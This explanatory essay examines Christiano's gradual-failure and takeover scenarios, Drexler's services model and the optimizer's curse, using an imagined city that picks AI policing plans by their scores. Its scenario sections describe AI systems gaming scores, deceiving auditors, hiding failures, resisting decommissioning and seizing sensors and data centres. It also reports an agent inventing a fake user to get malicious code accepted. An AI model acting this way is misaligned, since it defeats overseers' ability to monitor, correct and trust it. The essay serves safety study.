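# Choosing AI-proposed plans by measurable results: Christiano's gradual-failure scenario and Drexler's services model

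## What is the worry about choosing AI plans by their measurable results?

AI systems can propose plans and leave people to decide which ones to adopt. People very often compare these plans by numbers, such as last year's results or a forecast of next year's. Some AI safety researchers worry that if a society keeps choosing this way while the systems supplying the plans keep improving, it could end up with excellent numbers and little of what the numbers were meant to track. In 2019, Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, described a slow failure of this kind. The same year, Eric Drexler, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that advanced AI could take the form of services that offer options while people make the decisions. It is not obvious that leaving the decisions to people would prevent the failure Christiano described.

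### A city chooses a policing plan

Suppose a city buys planning from several AI services. Each spring the services propose policing plans for the coming year, covering where patrols go, which stations stay open and how residents file complaints. Each plan includes a forecast of how many crimes residents will report to the police. The elected mayor picks the plan with the lowest forecast. A year later the city renews its contracts with the services whose plans reduced the number of reported crimes. No AI system gives orders to a police officer, and voters who dislike the outcome can elect someone else.

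Parts of this arrangement are decades old. In 1994 New York's police commissioner, William Bratton, launched CompStat, which required precinct commanders to map crime in their areas and defend their strategies at weekly meetings. Murders in the city fell from 1,927 in 1993 to 673 in 2000, though criminologists still disagree about how much CompStat contributed to the drop, as Appel (2026) notes in *How New York City Can Use Artificial Intelligence*. Appel wants the city to use AI models to predict disorder as well, so that it can send services before problems grow. In Dubai, AI maps already guide police patrols in real time (Ali 2026, *Dubai Police's AI maps track emergencies and guide patrols in real time*). The imagined city differs mainly in choosing between whole plans by a single number.

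In this debate, a *plan* is a course of action that an AI system proposes for people to adopt or reject. Its *ends* are what people ultimately want it to achieve, whether or not anyone can measure that. The ends of a policing plan presumably include fewer robberies and beatings, and officers whom residents can trust. An *indicator* is a quantity that people can observe and use to score a plan, such as the number of reported crimes. An indicator becomes a *proxy* when people use it in place of an end.

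Proxies are common. In the forthcoming paper *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth lists test scores as a proxy for education, step counts for health and citation counts for good research. Neth says proxies are useful because they let people make decisions when the thing they value is too complicated to measure. A mayor who waited for a direct measure of safety would never choose a plan. Using reported crime as a proxy is therefore not a mistake in itself, but whether the mayor's method works depends on how well reported crime tracks safety once people select plans by it.

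Reported crime and crime are quite far apart to begin with. In the United States, victims or others reported almost half of all violent victimizations to the police in 2024, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS*, which draws on a national survey of victims. The share ran from 24% for rape and sexual assault to 73% for robbery. A plan can therefore lower the count either by preventing crimes or by discouraging reports. Suppose the city has 10,000 violent crimes a year and its residents report half of them, so that the count stands at 5,000. Three services offer plans (the figures are invented):

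| Plan | Violent crimes | Share reported | Reported crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: better street lighting and more patrols on the worst blocks | 9,000 | 50% | 4,500 |
| B: closed front desks and a long online form for complaints | 10,000 | 40% | 4,000 |
| C: officers who know the area and follow up with every victim | 8,500 | 60% | 5,100 |

The mayor picks B. Plan C would have prevented the most crime, but it comes last because victims who trust the police report crimes more often. Nobody has lied to the mayor. The forecast for B may be perfectly accurate, and B might even be honestly described as a modernization of the complaints process that saves money. More accurate forecasting would not help, because the forecasts predict reported crime rather than all crime.

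Reported crime has a decent record as a proxy for actual crime. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (2025) charts total and reported violence from 1993 onward and notes that the two rates followed a similar trend. But that correlation comes from whatever mix of policies cities happened to try, so it gives little assurance about a plan chosen for having the lowest count of reported crimes. The same doubt applies to other indicators. Appel's case for AI planning in New York rests partly on a 13% rise in quality-of-life calls to 911 under the current mayor. The rise may reflect more disorder, or more residents who think a call is worth making.

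Police records also differ from what residents report. In July 2026 the inspector general of Washington, D.C. found a "prolonged, systemic breakdown" in the controls on the city's crime data, after reviewing the years 2015 to 2025. The inspectors traced classification errors to the city's loss in 2013 of an independent unit that reviewed the statistics. They noted that the police use the data to plan operations, the city uses it to allocate resources, and the public uses it to judge safety. Fields (2026) reported in *Washington crime stats system experienced a 'systemic breakdown' of internal controls* that the inspectors did not indicate fraud or intent.

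It is still disputed whether anyone in Washington deliberately manipulated the figures. In May the police department put 13 officers on leave after an internal investigation into alleged manipulation. The former police chief denied any wrongdoing, and the interim chief said that homicides, shootings and carjackings had in fact fallen since 2023, according to Lybrand (2026), in *13 DC police officers placed on leave following probe*. The case is therefore weak evidence that pressure to improve a figure makes it unreliable, but better evidence that a city can base its plans on faulty figures for a decade, even without AI.

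### Foresight, results and Bob's vote

The mayor could instead have chosen by reading the plans. Someone who reads plan A can see that robbers favour certain dark blocks, that lighting would make those blocks riskier for them, and that residents would welcome it. *Judging by foresight* means accepting a plan because one understands what it will do and why that is good. *Judging by results* means accepting a plan, or the system that made it, because its indicators came out well or someone forecasts that they will. The mayor judged by results twice, first by relying on the forecasts and then by renewing contracts based on last year's count. A mayor judging by foresight would probably have objected to closing the front desks.

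Most real decisions combine judging a plan by reading it with judging it by its results, and neither method is simply better. Sensible-looking plans often fail, and measuring results reveals failures that no amount of reading would. Judging by results also works when nobody understands the plan, which is a large advantage if AI systems come to propose plans too complicated for a mayor's office to follow.

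In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) uses the example of a voter named Bob to illustrate what judging by results cannot do. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work, or build a good predictive model of Bob and search it for whatever would persuade him. Christiano argues that such methods are powerful for any goal that people can easily measure over a short time. But he claims that trial and error cannot help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, that is, whether her winning would help create the kind of society he wants. To help Bob with that, someone has to understand what they are doing and why it will turn out well. They still need data to improve, but they also need to understand what to learn from it.

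Trial and error works in the first task because a vote happens on a known day and a campaign can test its messages beforehand on thousands of people like Bob. It fails in the second because Alice's victory happens only once, its effects may take years to emerge, and whether it was good for society by Bob's standards depends partly on what he would think after reflection. The helper could look for a quicker signal, such as how confident Bob says he feels in his decision. But the trials would then select for whatever makes Bob feel confident, and flattery might do that as well as good information, so the second task would turn back into the first. Christiano lists several similar pairs, including reducing someone's feeling of uncertainty versus increasing their knowledge, and reducing reported crimes versus actually preventing crime.

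One could object that the line between the two tasks is less sharp than Bob's case suggests. It is easier to check whether crime was prevented than whether an election served Bob's deepest hopes, because the city could survey victims every year, as the federal government does. The survey would also be an indicator with blind spots, but a much closer one. The policing example therefore falls somewhere between the two tasks. It is a fair test because the mayor has a remedy available, and the issue is whether anyone will use it.

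### The scenario and the services

The *gradual-failure scenario* is Part I of Christiano's two-part post. In it, machine learning makes people much better at reaching easily measured goals but helps less with other goals. People use it to pursue proxies in companies, police forces and legislatures. Improving the proxies gradually stops serving the goals they stand for, and eventually optimization for easily measured goals shapes society more than human intentions do. In his policing example, law enforcement reduces complaints and increases the public's reported sense of security, eventually by hiding failures and suppressing complaints. There may never be a moment when people agree that things have gone wrong. AI systems do not directly cause human extinction in this scenario, as Clarke (2020) points out in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, so it amounts to a permanent loss only if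 people become unable to reverse it.

Part II is about a different failure, in which AI systems seek influence. Training searches through a huge number of possible behaviors and keeps those that score well. A system that sought influence would score well too, because pleasing its trainers is a good way to gain influence. It would make itself useful for as long as that helped it gain influence, then might stop abruptly, perhaps during a war or a natural disaster. Christiano imagines a law enforcement system that starts seizing resources and resisting attempts to decommission it.

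Part I of Christiano's scenario does not require an influence-seeking system. Plan B could come from software that did exactly what the city rewarded. If the city had scored plans by a survey of victims, the same software would have looked for plans that did well on the survey. An influence-seeking system would also do well on the survey, so a better indicator protects much less against it. Christiano thinks the two failures overlap in practice. He sees no clear line between a proxy that has broken down completely and a system that was not pursuing the proxy at all, and he thinks entrenched influence-seekers could turn the slow failure into a sudden one.

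Drexler's *services model* describes advanced AI as many systems that each perform a bounded task, such as translating a text, and then stop. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that such services could together do anything a single all-purpose AI agent could, including developing new services, so nobody has a compelling practical reason to build an agent with broad goals of its own. For large decisions, services would suggest sets of options with their projected costs, benefits and risks, and people would choose. Drexler reasons that a system able to make excellent decisions could also suggest excellent options, and he expects senior decision makers to keep their authority. But he warns that market competition may favour appealing advice over helpful advice.

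In his *Book Review* of Drexler's report, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) described Christiano's worry as one about AI services, which might be naturally better at raising clicks or profits than at doing people good in some vaguer sense. He noted that Drexler does not specifically discuss this imbalance, but it seemed to him to fit the spirit of Drexler's concerns.

### What would count as an answer

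The imagined city runs on something like the services model. Its AI systems only do bounded work and offer options. We can therefore ask whether the way people choose plans can still displace human goals when no AI system holds power or has goals of its own.

The answer would be yes only if, over a long run of choices made by people with the right to make them, the indicators improved while the ends did not. The method of choosing would have to be responsible for the gap, meaning that the same people would have done better by reading the plans or scoring them differently. The gap would also have to persist because people did not notice it or could no longer do anything about it. One bad year with plan B would not be enough. A city that adopted the online form to save money, knowing it would put victims off, would not count either, because saving money is also something people want, even if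 the trade-off is a bad one.

AI plans also have to be compared with what people would have done without them. Human police chiefs chase crime figures too. When Clarke gave biased predictive policing as an example of short-term incentives, the AI researcher Rohin Shah asked in a comment whether people might, on reflection, prefer a biased algorithm to biased humans if the algorithm led to less crime and lower costs. Clarke conceded that the algorithm could sometimes be the right choice, but added that adopting it might entrench it or set a precedent for later, more capable systems. If Clarke is right, a choice can be reasonable in a particular case and still contribute to the gradual failure.

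The answer is no if people keep finding out when the count of reported crimes no longer reflects their safety, and can still act on it. For example, the mayor's office might survey victims, find that the share of crimes reported has dropped from 50% to 40%, and then reopen the front desks and change supplier. Next spring's plans may exploit some weakness in the survey, which the city would also have to fix. If the fixes keep pace with the problems, the answer is still no, even with a good deal of waste along the way. Christiano expects them to keep pace only for a while.

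## How does Christiano's scenario lead from useful measures to lost control?

The gradual-failure scenario starts from measures that work. Profit, reported crime and survey answers all carry real information, and for some years AI systems that improve them probably do make people better off. *What failure looks like* gives a reason to expect this to stop, and a reason why people who see the problem might be unable to fix it. Set out in order, the argument goes roughly like this:

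1. People already find it easier to pursue goals they can measure over short periods. Machine learning widens the gap, because it lets them try a huge number of strategies and keep whatever scores well.
2. To use this power for things they care about, people build proxies, such as profit for value to customers.
3. Under so much optimization, the proxies come apart from the ends.
4. People notice, improve the proxies and restrict the worst abuses. For a while this works.
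5. Society grows too complex for human reasoning to find the repairs. People hand the repair work over to trial and error as well, and judge it by some other easily measured result, perhaps over a longer period.
6. Large reforms now run into the combined effect of millions of systems optimizing simple goals, and people lose any real influence over where society is heading.

The claim about the widening gap is comparative. About two years after the post, a critic on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, objected that AI should also improve people's ability to steer the future. Christiano agreed, but said that human reasoning, currently almost the only thing steering society, will become weaker relative to automated reasoning even if everyone benefits. The critic answered that a writer a few centuries ago could have said the same about human muscle and machines.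 Christiano replied that he could not see how physical power would serve some long-term goals and not others, whereas automated reasoning might. So the argument depends on AI serving some goals better than others, and powerful AI alone does not create that imbalance. If AI systems became as good at helping Bob decide whether to vote for Alice as at winning his vote, the scenario would not begin.

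Firms, governments and individuals pursue a mixture of goals, only some of which are easy to measure. Christiano expects those who pursue the measurable goals to succeed more often and so to control a growing share of resources. He does not assume that competition becomes fiercer.

The argument depends mostly on how people repair flawed measures. In the imagined city, the mayor's staff can probably spot once or twice that plans are doing well on a victim survey without making anyone safer. After some years the city has forty indicators, the plans affect housing and insurance as well as patrols, and nobody in the office can tell which figures to distrust. The mayor buys another AI service to revise the indicators, and chooses the supplier by how few scandals its other client cities have had in the past five years. A supplier could earn a good record by keeping a city's statistics accurate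 or by making its failures hard to discover.

The claim that reforms would be blocked is the least developed part of Christiano's scenario, at only one sentence. One critic saw no good reason why millions of optimizers should push in the same direction, and expected their effects mostly to cancel out. That is plausible for most questions, since one firm's system may be working to raise a price that another's is working to lower. But it is less plausible for a reform that makes measurement stricter, because this would lower many scores at once, and each system could produce plans for getting around the reform without coordinating with the others.

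### Four institutions and no agreed alarm

Christiano gives four examples. Companies start by delivering value to consumers, as measured by profit, but eventually earn that profit mostly by manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Investors own shares in these companies and sometimes try to use their gains to change the world, but eventually their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have had an impact. Police forces go beyond hiding failures and begin coercing citizens. Legislators pass laws that seem to address real problems, but in time the most successful laws weaken people's ability to perceive problems at all.

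Christiano does not directly explain why the courts would not stop corporate extortion and theft, which are already crimes, but his cases together suggest an answer. Stopping corporate theft would require police who recorded it, legislators who understood it and wealthy people willing to pay for a remedy. In the scenario, the police records look good, the legislators have a convincing account of why things are fine, and the wealthy receive reports of remedies that do not exist. Society could fix any one of these failures if the other institutions still worked.

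Christiano gives several reasons why there may be no point at which people agree that things have gone wrong. Many ordinary people vaguely sense that something is off and may support populist reforms, but these are poorly aimed. Intellectuals are honestly uncertain, since people really are getting richer for a while. The problems also look familiar, because companies already lobby against the public interest and people who act on behalf of others already serve themselves. Someone could reasonably argue that the purposes AI systems end up serving are no worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Finally, looking prosperous is one of the easily measured goals that the whole system is optimizing, so apparent prosperity, the most natural evidence that all is well, is also the least trustworthy.

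### The factories nobody understands

In April 2021 Christiano published an informal story that fills in much of what the earlier post left abstract. At the start, AI systems run factories and warehouses, manage investments and help the US Defense Department decide which drones to buy. People can follow what is going on at first, but the designs later become too complex for them to understand. Nobody knows exactly what the robots in a new factory are doing or why, so nobody can weigh a design's cost against its quality and robustness. The case for an investment rests on strange claims about the economy over the next six months.

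At that point people can no longer tell a good factory design from a bad one, so they cannot train a system to produce designs that look good to them. They judge by results instead. Companies pay their shareholders, customers like the products, account balances go up and American cities survive in elaborate war games. In the 2019 post people drift towards trial and error because it is so effective, whereas here they have no other way to judge. A mayor in the same position could not have picked plan C by reading it.

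Judging by results soon leads to failures that people can catch. An AI financial adviser puts a client into a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money, and many people lose a lot before regulators shut it down. A factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter when there is no revenue behind it. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as messages from the city still look fine.

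People respond to failures with sensible repairs. When a fraud comes to light, they give the system a large penalty in training. When someone corrects an audit, they replace the old figure with the corrected one and also penalize the system. They use satellites to check what the city reports in its own messages. The systems learn to treat early figures only as signs of the real target, which now includes having nothing look suspicious next year. People also audit the auditors, put cameras in their offices, record their email and back up each camera with a hundred others.

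This works for a long time. When drones begin to kidnap and extort people, and nobody can trace them to an owner, new rules and surveillance make the attacks traceable. Hardly anyone understands how the rules work, but people can see that their lives are safe. They are healthier and happier in every way they can measure. Many are also frightened, and they still understand enough to shut the automated economy down. But a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant, and its AI systems can show it good forecasts of that outcome.

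Warnings from AI watchdogs stop being useful before the cameras stop working. At first, the watchdogs can explain why some development is dangerous, and people act on what they learn. Later, nobody can tell a real danger from an invented one. Auditors trained to be sceptical always report a problem but cannot demonstrate it in terms a person would follow, while other auditors report no problem. Investigators who take a factory apart find huge numbers of incomprehensible components and have to ask another AI system whether the factory makes widgets or weapons.

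In the scenario, people avoid any catastrophe that would show up on camera, because it would also show up in the forecasts. Eventually, the systems for detecting failure fail instead. AI systems plant weaknesses in the sensors, cut communications and seize data centres. They permanently replace the recorded data with images of good news, so the world looks perfect by every recorded measure. They stop or kill the people who try to intervene, and everyone else is dead or powerless.

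In Christiano's scenario, people can use their existing sensors to build new ones, but the new ones still have to optimize something people can already measure. To make real improvements, someone has to anticipate a problem by thinking about it, or recognize which of many frightening stories is true. So judging by results keeps working only while someone uses foresight to improve the indicators. People in the scenario are always slow at this, and eventually designing better monitoring becomes too sophisticated for them to follow, and they lose control of it.

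### What each machine is searching for

When a reader asked whether the fault lay in each machine or in the ecosystem of machines, Christiano answered that it lay in each machine. Each one searches for a plan whose outcome people will judge to be good in hindsight. Together the machines bring about a world that looks good in hindsight, but people do not get what they want because no machine was working towards that. He specifically ruled out the reading in which helpful machines get in each other's way.

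One of his examples is a system that prepares financial reports. It considers many wordings, predicts what an auditor would notice in each and picks one that deflects attention from a Ponzi scheme, although it could also predict that the client would object. This goes further than plan B in the imagined city, where the software only had to find that closing front desks lowers the count. It did not need to predict the mayor's objections or plan around them.

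In his workshop talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) imagined an AI system that wrecks a server and gets a low score for it. Further training might produce a system that avoids such tricks, or one that makes sure nobody ever marks them as bad. Either would escape the penalty, and he thought it very unclear which one training would produce. He also doubted that people would see deceptions grow steadily from small to large, because a half-measure that people catch is simply a mistake for the system. If he is right, a quiet period after a few early scandals would offer little reassurance, since both kinds of system would produce one.

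He told the workshop that if these problems were real, clear experimental evidence would probably arrive in advance. Some of that evidence has now arrived. Christiano (2026) argued in three lectures in Toronto in November, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, that training now produces models that cheat and lie to get high scores, and that penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly.

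### Does the scenario need agents?

Whether Christiano's argument applies to Drexler's bounded services depends on what kind of AI it assumes. The Alignment Forum critic first took Part I to be about narrow, non-agentic systems, which are good at one kind of task and do not plan towards goals in the wider world. On that reading, the critic found the scenario hard to believe, because it was unclear how anyone would train a narrow system on whether a certain kind of extortion leads to an arrest months later, or how police software would keep independent surveys from revealing its failures. Doing these things despite creative human opposition seems to require reasoning about as general as a person's. But a system that general should also be easier to train on vague goals, as people are, so there should be less pressure to use measurable ones.

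Christiano replied that he had not meant to draw that distinction and that Part I does not discuss narrowness or agency. Its systems may understand the world in detail and know very well what they are doing. People choose a system by trial and error, trying it and looking at the outcome, because they do not understand what it does. The critic then added a note to the post saying that they had apparently misread Christiano's argument and no longer fully endorsed that part of the post.

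Even after the note, the critic doubted that training on short tasks would give a system a lasting preference for measurable goals. The critic argued that reducing reported crime over ten minutes has little in common with reducing it over ten years, so developers would more likely train a system on a wide range of instructions and rely on it to follow new ones. Christiano thought that a very natural way for a system to learn to follow instructions was to do whatever the person giving the instructions would rate highly, which leads back to his scenario.

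They also disagreed about how much feedback developers could collect. Training needs a great deal of easily collected feedback, while a decision to deploy or withdraw a system can rest on a few checks that each require much more work. The critic argued that a system would not game these checks because it had never trained on them. Christiano expected a smaller gap between the feedback available for training and for these decisions. Collecting 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans seemed realistic to him, and if training could handle periods from a second to a month, a factor of more than two million, then extending it from a month to two years seemed a small step. But he gave roughly even odds that training on consequences over usefully long periods would take too many resources, and he thought the general question of how such training carries over was wide open.

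Their examples of simple software are more relevant to services. The critic suggested that Facebook's news feed steers society towards political polarization in a weak sense, without being an agent. Christiano thought it did so only in the way that a toaster steers the world towards more toast. Improving a toaster does not make it better at shaping the future. But he argued that A/B testing, extended to more people and longer periods, would in fact steer the future towards whatever the company running the tests selected for. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of something, such as a web page, to different users and keeps the one that scores better. Neither version has a goal, so the steering comes entirely from the selection.

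Christiano's argument can therefore apply to services. A service can do one bounded task, such as writing a financial report, and still have won a long competition judged by results. It might know too little about the world to do more than close a front desk. But Drexler claims that services could together do anything a general agent could, so he cannot rely on their being too weak to do harm. Part II of *What failure looks like* gives his approach some support. Christiano says there that avoiding end-to-end optimization (training a whole chain of steps on its final result alone) may help people understand and control the reasoning inside. Drexler's division of work into separate tasks could do this, provided that people inspect the intermediate steps and do not simply keep whichever chain gives the best result.

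### How likely, how soon and how it ends

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies risks from advanced AI, complained in the comments on Christiano's 2019 post that it misled people into thinking the gradual failure lasts for centuries and leaves everyone alive. A Vox article had described Part I as a future of human irrelevance, with no robot armies taking over. Shulman thought that AI systems pursuing bad proxies would end up controlling military force that even a united humanity could not defeat, and that Christiano should make this clear.

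Christiano conceded part of this. He did not see robot armies as a short-term concern in Part I, because people could probably build AI that avoids killing anyone, for instance by training it to produce videos of outcomes that people find acceptable. The videos would still look fine when things went wrong. But he agreed that a robot takeover would follow fairly soon in calendar time, perhaps about a year later, mostly because he expected explosive technological growth. He had focused on the earlier period because it was the last time people could still have done something. He said the post's remark about humanity spreading through the stars was the worst source of confusion.

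Shulman also argued that the middle stage is unstable. If people have fairly well-aligned AI, they will use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo things like manipulation for clicks. If they have already lost the power to undo such things, they will soon lose nearly everything else. On this view, the period in which human values are one weak force among many would be short, if it occurred at all. Whether a short period would give people enough time to correct course depends on competition and on how easily they can reverse their choices, which the scenario mostly takes for granted.

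Christiano did not present either story as his forecast. He told Shulman in 2019 that in his median outcome, people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. He had tried to describe the middle case among the failures, which he thought was one where people avoid the most overt disasters for a good while. In the 2021 story, alignment is harder, society is more competent and the outcome is worse than he expected. He put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of those axes. He also thought it quite likely that things would become a complete mess much earlier, with AI systems openly committing fraud and people unable to agree on a response.

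By November 2026 Christiano was far more alarmed than in 2019, at least about how soon an AI takeover could come. He told his Toronto audience that there is a high risk of one within three years, as Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'*. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and that nobody can stop them. He put the chance at roughly even if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and hoped it would be much lower in practice. He stressed that no such number comes from a quantitative model. In September he had estimated the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). When Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, asked him about the next year, he said the risk was closer to 10% than to 1%.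 On these figures, a takeover in the near term is still less likely than not.

Christiano now mainly describes a sudden takeover. One of his examples was an AI agent based on Anthropic's Claude that posted malicious code during a safety evaluation, then invented a second user to persuade the software's maintainer that the code was acceptable. An agent deceiving people to complete a task is good evidence for the kind of behaviour in the 2021 story, but much weaker evidence that a city choosing honest-looking plans by their results would lose sight of its goals over ten or twenty years.

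People are also confused for different reasons in the two scenarios. In remarks that Gibbs (2026) reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Christiano said it would be "very unclear what is happening" in a takeover attempt, because an AI system could recruit human allies and play governments, companies and the public off against one another. In the 2019 post, people are confused mainly because they are getting richer and have reasonable grounds to disagree about whether anything is wrong. The clearest link between the old scenario and the new warning is a prediction recounted in BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). Christiano expects that people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and will have to rely on AI systems to measure and review other AI systems.

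## Why does picking the best-scoring plan favour plans that are worse than they score?

In the imagined city, plan B won because reported crime was the wrong thing to count. Suppose the city instead scores plans by forecasts of how much crime they will actually prevent, and the forecasters are honest and right on average. The winning plan will still tend to prevent less crime than forecast, as long as the forecasts contain some error and the mayor picks the plan with the highest one.

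### The optimizer's curse

Let V be a plan's true value and E its *evaluation error*, meaning its score minus its true value. The score is then M = V + E. Suppose that across the available plans, V and E are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). An average plan is then worth 0, and a plan worth 2 is better than about 98% of the rest. Scores are too high as often as they are too low.

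A plan can score high because it is good or because its forecast was lucky, and most plans near the top have some of each. The score is the sum of V and E, which have the same distribution, so on average each makes up half of any given score. A plan that scores 4 is therefore worth 2 on average. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41, and the best of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's average score is therefore 1.54 × √2, about 2.18, and its average value is half that, 1.09.

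| Plans compared | Average score of the winner | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 |

Comparing more plans makes the winning score more misleading, but it also finds a better plan. A mayor who compares a thousand plans overestimates the winner by 2.29 instead of 1.09, and still gets a plan worth twice as much.

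*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the tendency of the highest-scoring option to be worth less than its score. Selecting the highest score causes this even when no single estimate is biased. If three options are equally good and the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 1, the winner scores on average 0.85 more than it is worth. The gap shrinks as the options' true values move apart, because a clearly better option can win without being overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their figures for this after a reader found a mistake in their simulation. When the true values are 1 apart, the gap is 0.54, not the 0.22 first printed. When they are 3 apart, it is only 0.07, and the best option wins 98% of the time. The curse is therefore largest when the options are equally good, in which case it doesn't matter which one is picked.

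For this reason, Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate, not a bad decision. In 2007, he and two colleagues independently described the same effect for someone who chooses between two options in many situations and then averages the estimated payoffs. A city that picked the best-scoring plan for each district and based its budget on the sum of the forecasts would be over-optimistic in the same way.

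An inflated estimate can still lead to a bad decision if the mayor compares the winner with a plan that wasn't chosen for its high score. Suppose the city's current plan has run for years and everyone knows it is worth 1.5. The best of ten new plans scores 2.18, so the mayor switches, expecting to gain 0.68. But the new plan is worth only 1.09 on average, so the city loses 0.41 on average by switching.

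Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction, in which the mayor starts from the value of an ordinary plan and moves only part of the way towards the score, moving less when the forecast is noisier. If true values have a variance of 1 and errors have a variance of s², the corrected estimate is M / (1 + s²). In the example above, this halves every score, which removes the disappointment but doesn't change the ranking. The ranking can change when some forecasts are noisier than others. Suppose a familiar kind of street-lighting plan scores 2 with an error variance of 0.25, and an untried scheme scores 3 with an error variance of 4. The corrected estimates are 1.6 and 0.6, so the lighting plan now ranks higher.

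According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), this seems the easiest form of the problem to beat. But the correction needs the right variances. If the mayor believes the error variance is 0.25 when it is really 1, the best of ten plans will seem worth 1.74 after correction, and the best of a thousand 3.67. They are actually worth 1.09 and 2.29, so the remaining disappointment more than doubles as the search grows. A wide search tends to find plans for which the correction is wrong.

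### When more search stops helping

So far this section has assumed that value and error are normally distributed, which makes very large errors extremely rare. A high score then most likely comes from a plan with both high value and a large error in its favour. For example, a plan worth 3 with an error of 3 is about 8,000 times more likely than an ordinary plan, worth 0, with an error of 6. High scores therefore remain good evidence of high value.

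Errors behave differently when their distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme result falls more slowly than any exponential curve. If the errors follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed curve, and the true values remain normal, an ordinary plan with an error of 6 is now more than eight times as likely as a plan worth 3 with an error of 3. The table shows what a plan with a given score is worth on average.

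| Score | Average value, normal errors | Average value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

With these heavy-tailed errors, about one plan in a thousand scores above 10, while with normal errors almost none would. So a mayor who compares a thousand plans will on average choose a worse one than a mayor who compares ten.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved general versions of both results in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, for someone who accepts only plans that score above a threshold and keeps raising it. If value and error are independent, the errors are heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense than the one above) and the true values have a sufficiently lighter tail, the average value of the accepted plans falls back to the average of all plans as the threshold rises. If the tail of the errors instead falls off very steeply,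 as a normal distribution's does, and there is no upper limit to how good a plan can be, the average value grows without limit. The results also apply to a cautious chooser who picks at random among all plans above the threshold, so this kind of caution does not prevent the first result if the threshold is high.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also modelled the measure as the goal plus an error. They found only a weak effect when the errors were normally distributed. But when the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scorers, much as in the last column of the table.

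Errors in scoring policing plans could plausibly be heavy-tailed if the city went back to counting reported crimes. The best plan might cut actual crime by 15%, while a new complaints system that loses most of what residents type into it could cut the count by 80%. Few plans distort the count this much, but one that does will outscore every plan that leaves the count accurate. In other fields, the plans' true values vary more than the errors. If a few research projects are worth thousands of times more than the rest and the forecasts are only moderately wrong, the projects with the highest scores will mostly be about as valuable as their scores suggest.

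The city could cap the scores, for example by treating any forecast reduction above 20% as 20%. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score prevents the catastrophic case but can cause other problems. A stock-trading system with capped rewards, for instance, would have no incentive to take account of huge gains or losses. Another common safeguard is to penalize a system for departing from its usual behaviour. Kwa and colleagues proved that this can fail when errors are heavy-tailed, because a system could behave as usual nearly all the time and very occasionally produce something with an enormous score. Its average score could then be arbitrarily high while its measured departure from usual behaviour stayed close to zero.

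They also tested two reward models, which are AI models trained to predict how people would rate a text, and found scores consistent with light tails. This is mildly good news for scoring AI systems' answers, but it is little evidence about forecasts of crime. The good result also requires value and error to be independent, and Kwa and colleagues think that in real systems they probably aren't.

An example from Kwa and colleagues shows why independence matters. Scores are exactly right for very good and very bad plans, but middling plans, whose value lies between −1 and 1, are scored with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 2. Nearly all very high scores then come from middling plans with large errors, because a middling plan that scores 8 by luck is far more common than a plan worth 8. Kwa and colleagues give the limiting value of the accepted plans as 0. On these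 assumptions it should be 1, because the better middling plans need slightly less luck to score highly, but in either case even an endless search yields only a middling plan.

### Services that know the scoring rule

In these models, errors fall on plans by chance. But if an AI service competing for the city's contract can learn how the city scores plans, it can adjust its plan until the score rises. Often it is easier to do this by increasing the scoring error than by improving the plan. Rewording a paragraph so that the scoring model overrates the plan takes a second, while finding a better way to prevent burglary might take years.

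*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts such failures by their mechanism. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. The paper classes the optimizer's curse as regressional, because selecting on a noisy measure also selects for the noise. The heavy-tailed case works the same way, with worse noise. Closing the front desks in plan B is a causal failure, because it changes the count without changing the amount of crime. When a service shapes its plans around the city's scoring rule, the failure is adversarial.

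The Bayesian correction helps much less in the adversarial case. The mayor can estimate the usual size of errors only from past plans, and a service that has learned the rule no longer produces errors of that size. The mayor may also underestimate how much selection has taken place, because each service might have discarded a million drafts before submitting one of the three plans the mayor sees.

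Some alignment researchers conclude more generally that developers should not build systems that propose plans by searching only for a high score from a grader, whether the grader is a formula, a trained model or a panel of wise people with years to deliberate. They argue that there are so many possible plans that nobody can check the grader on more than a tiny fraction of them, so it probably overrates some of them badly. Even a careful panel has such weaknesses, since a long, clever document might persuade it of something false. A system that searches only for a high score is in effect searching for these mistakes, even if nobody intended that, and it finds more of them as it becomes more capable.

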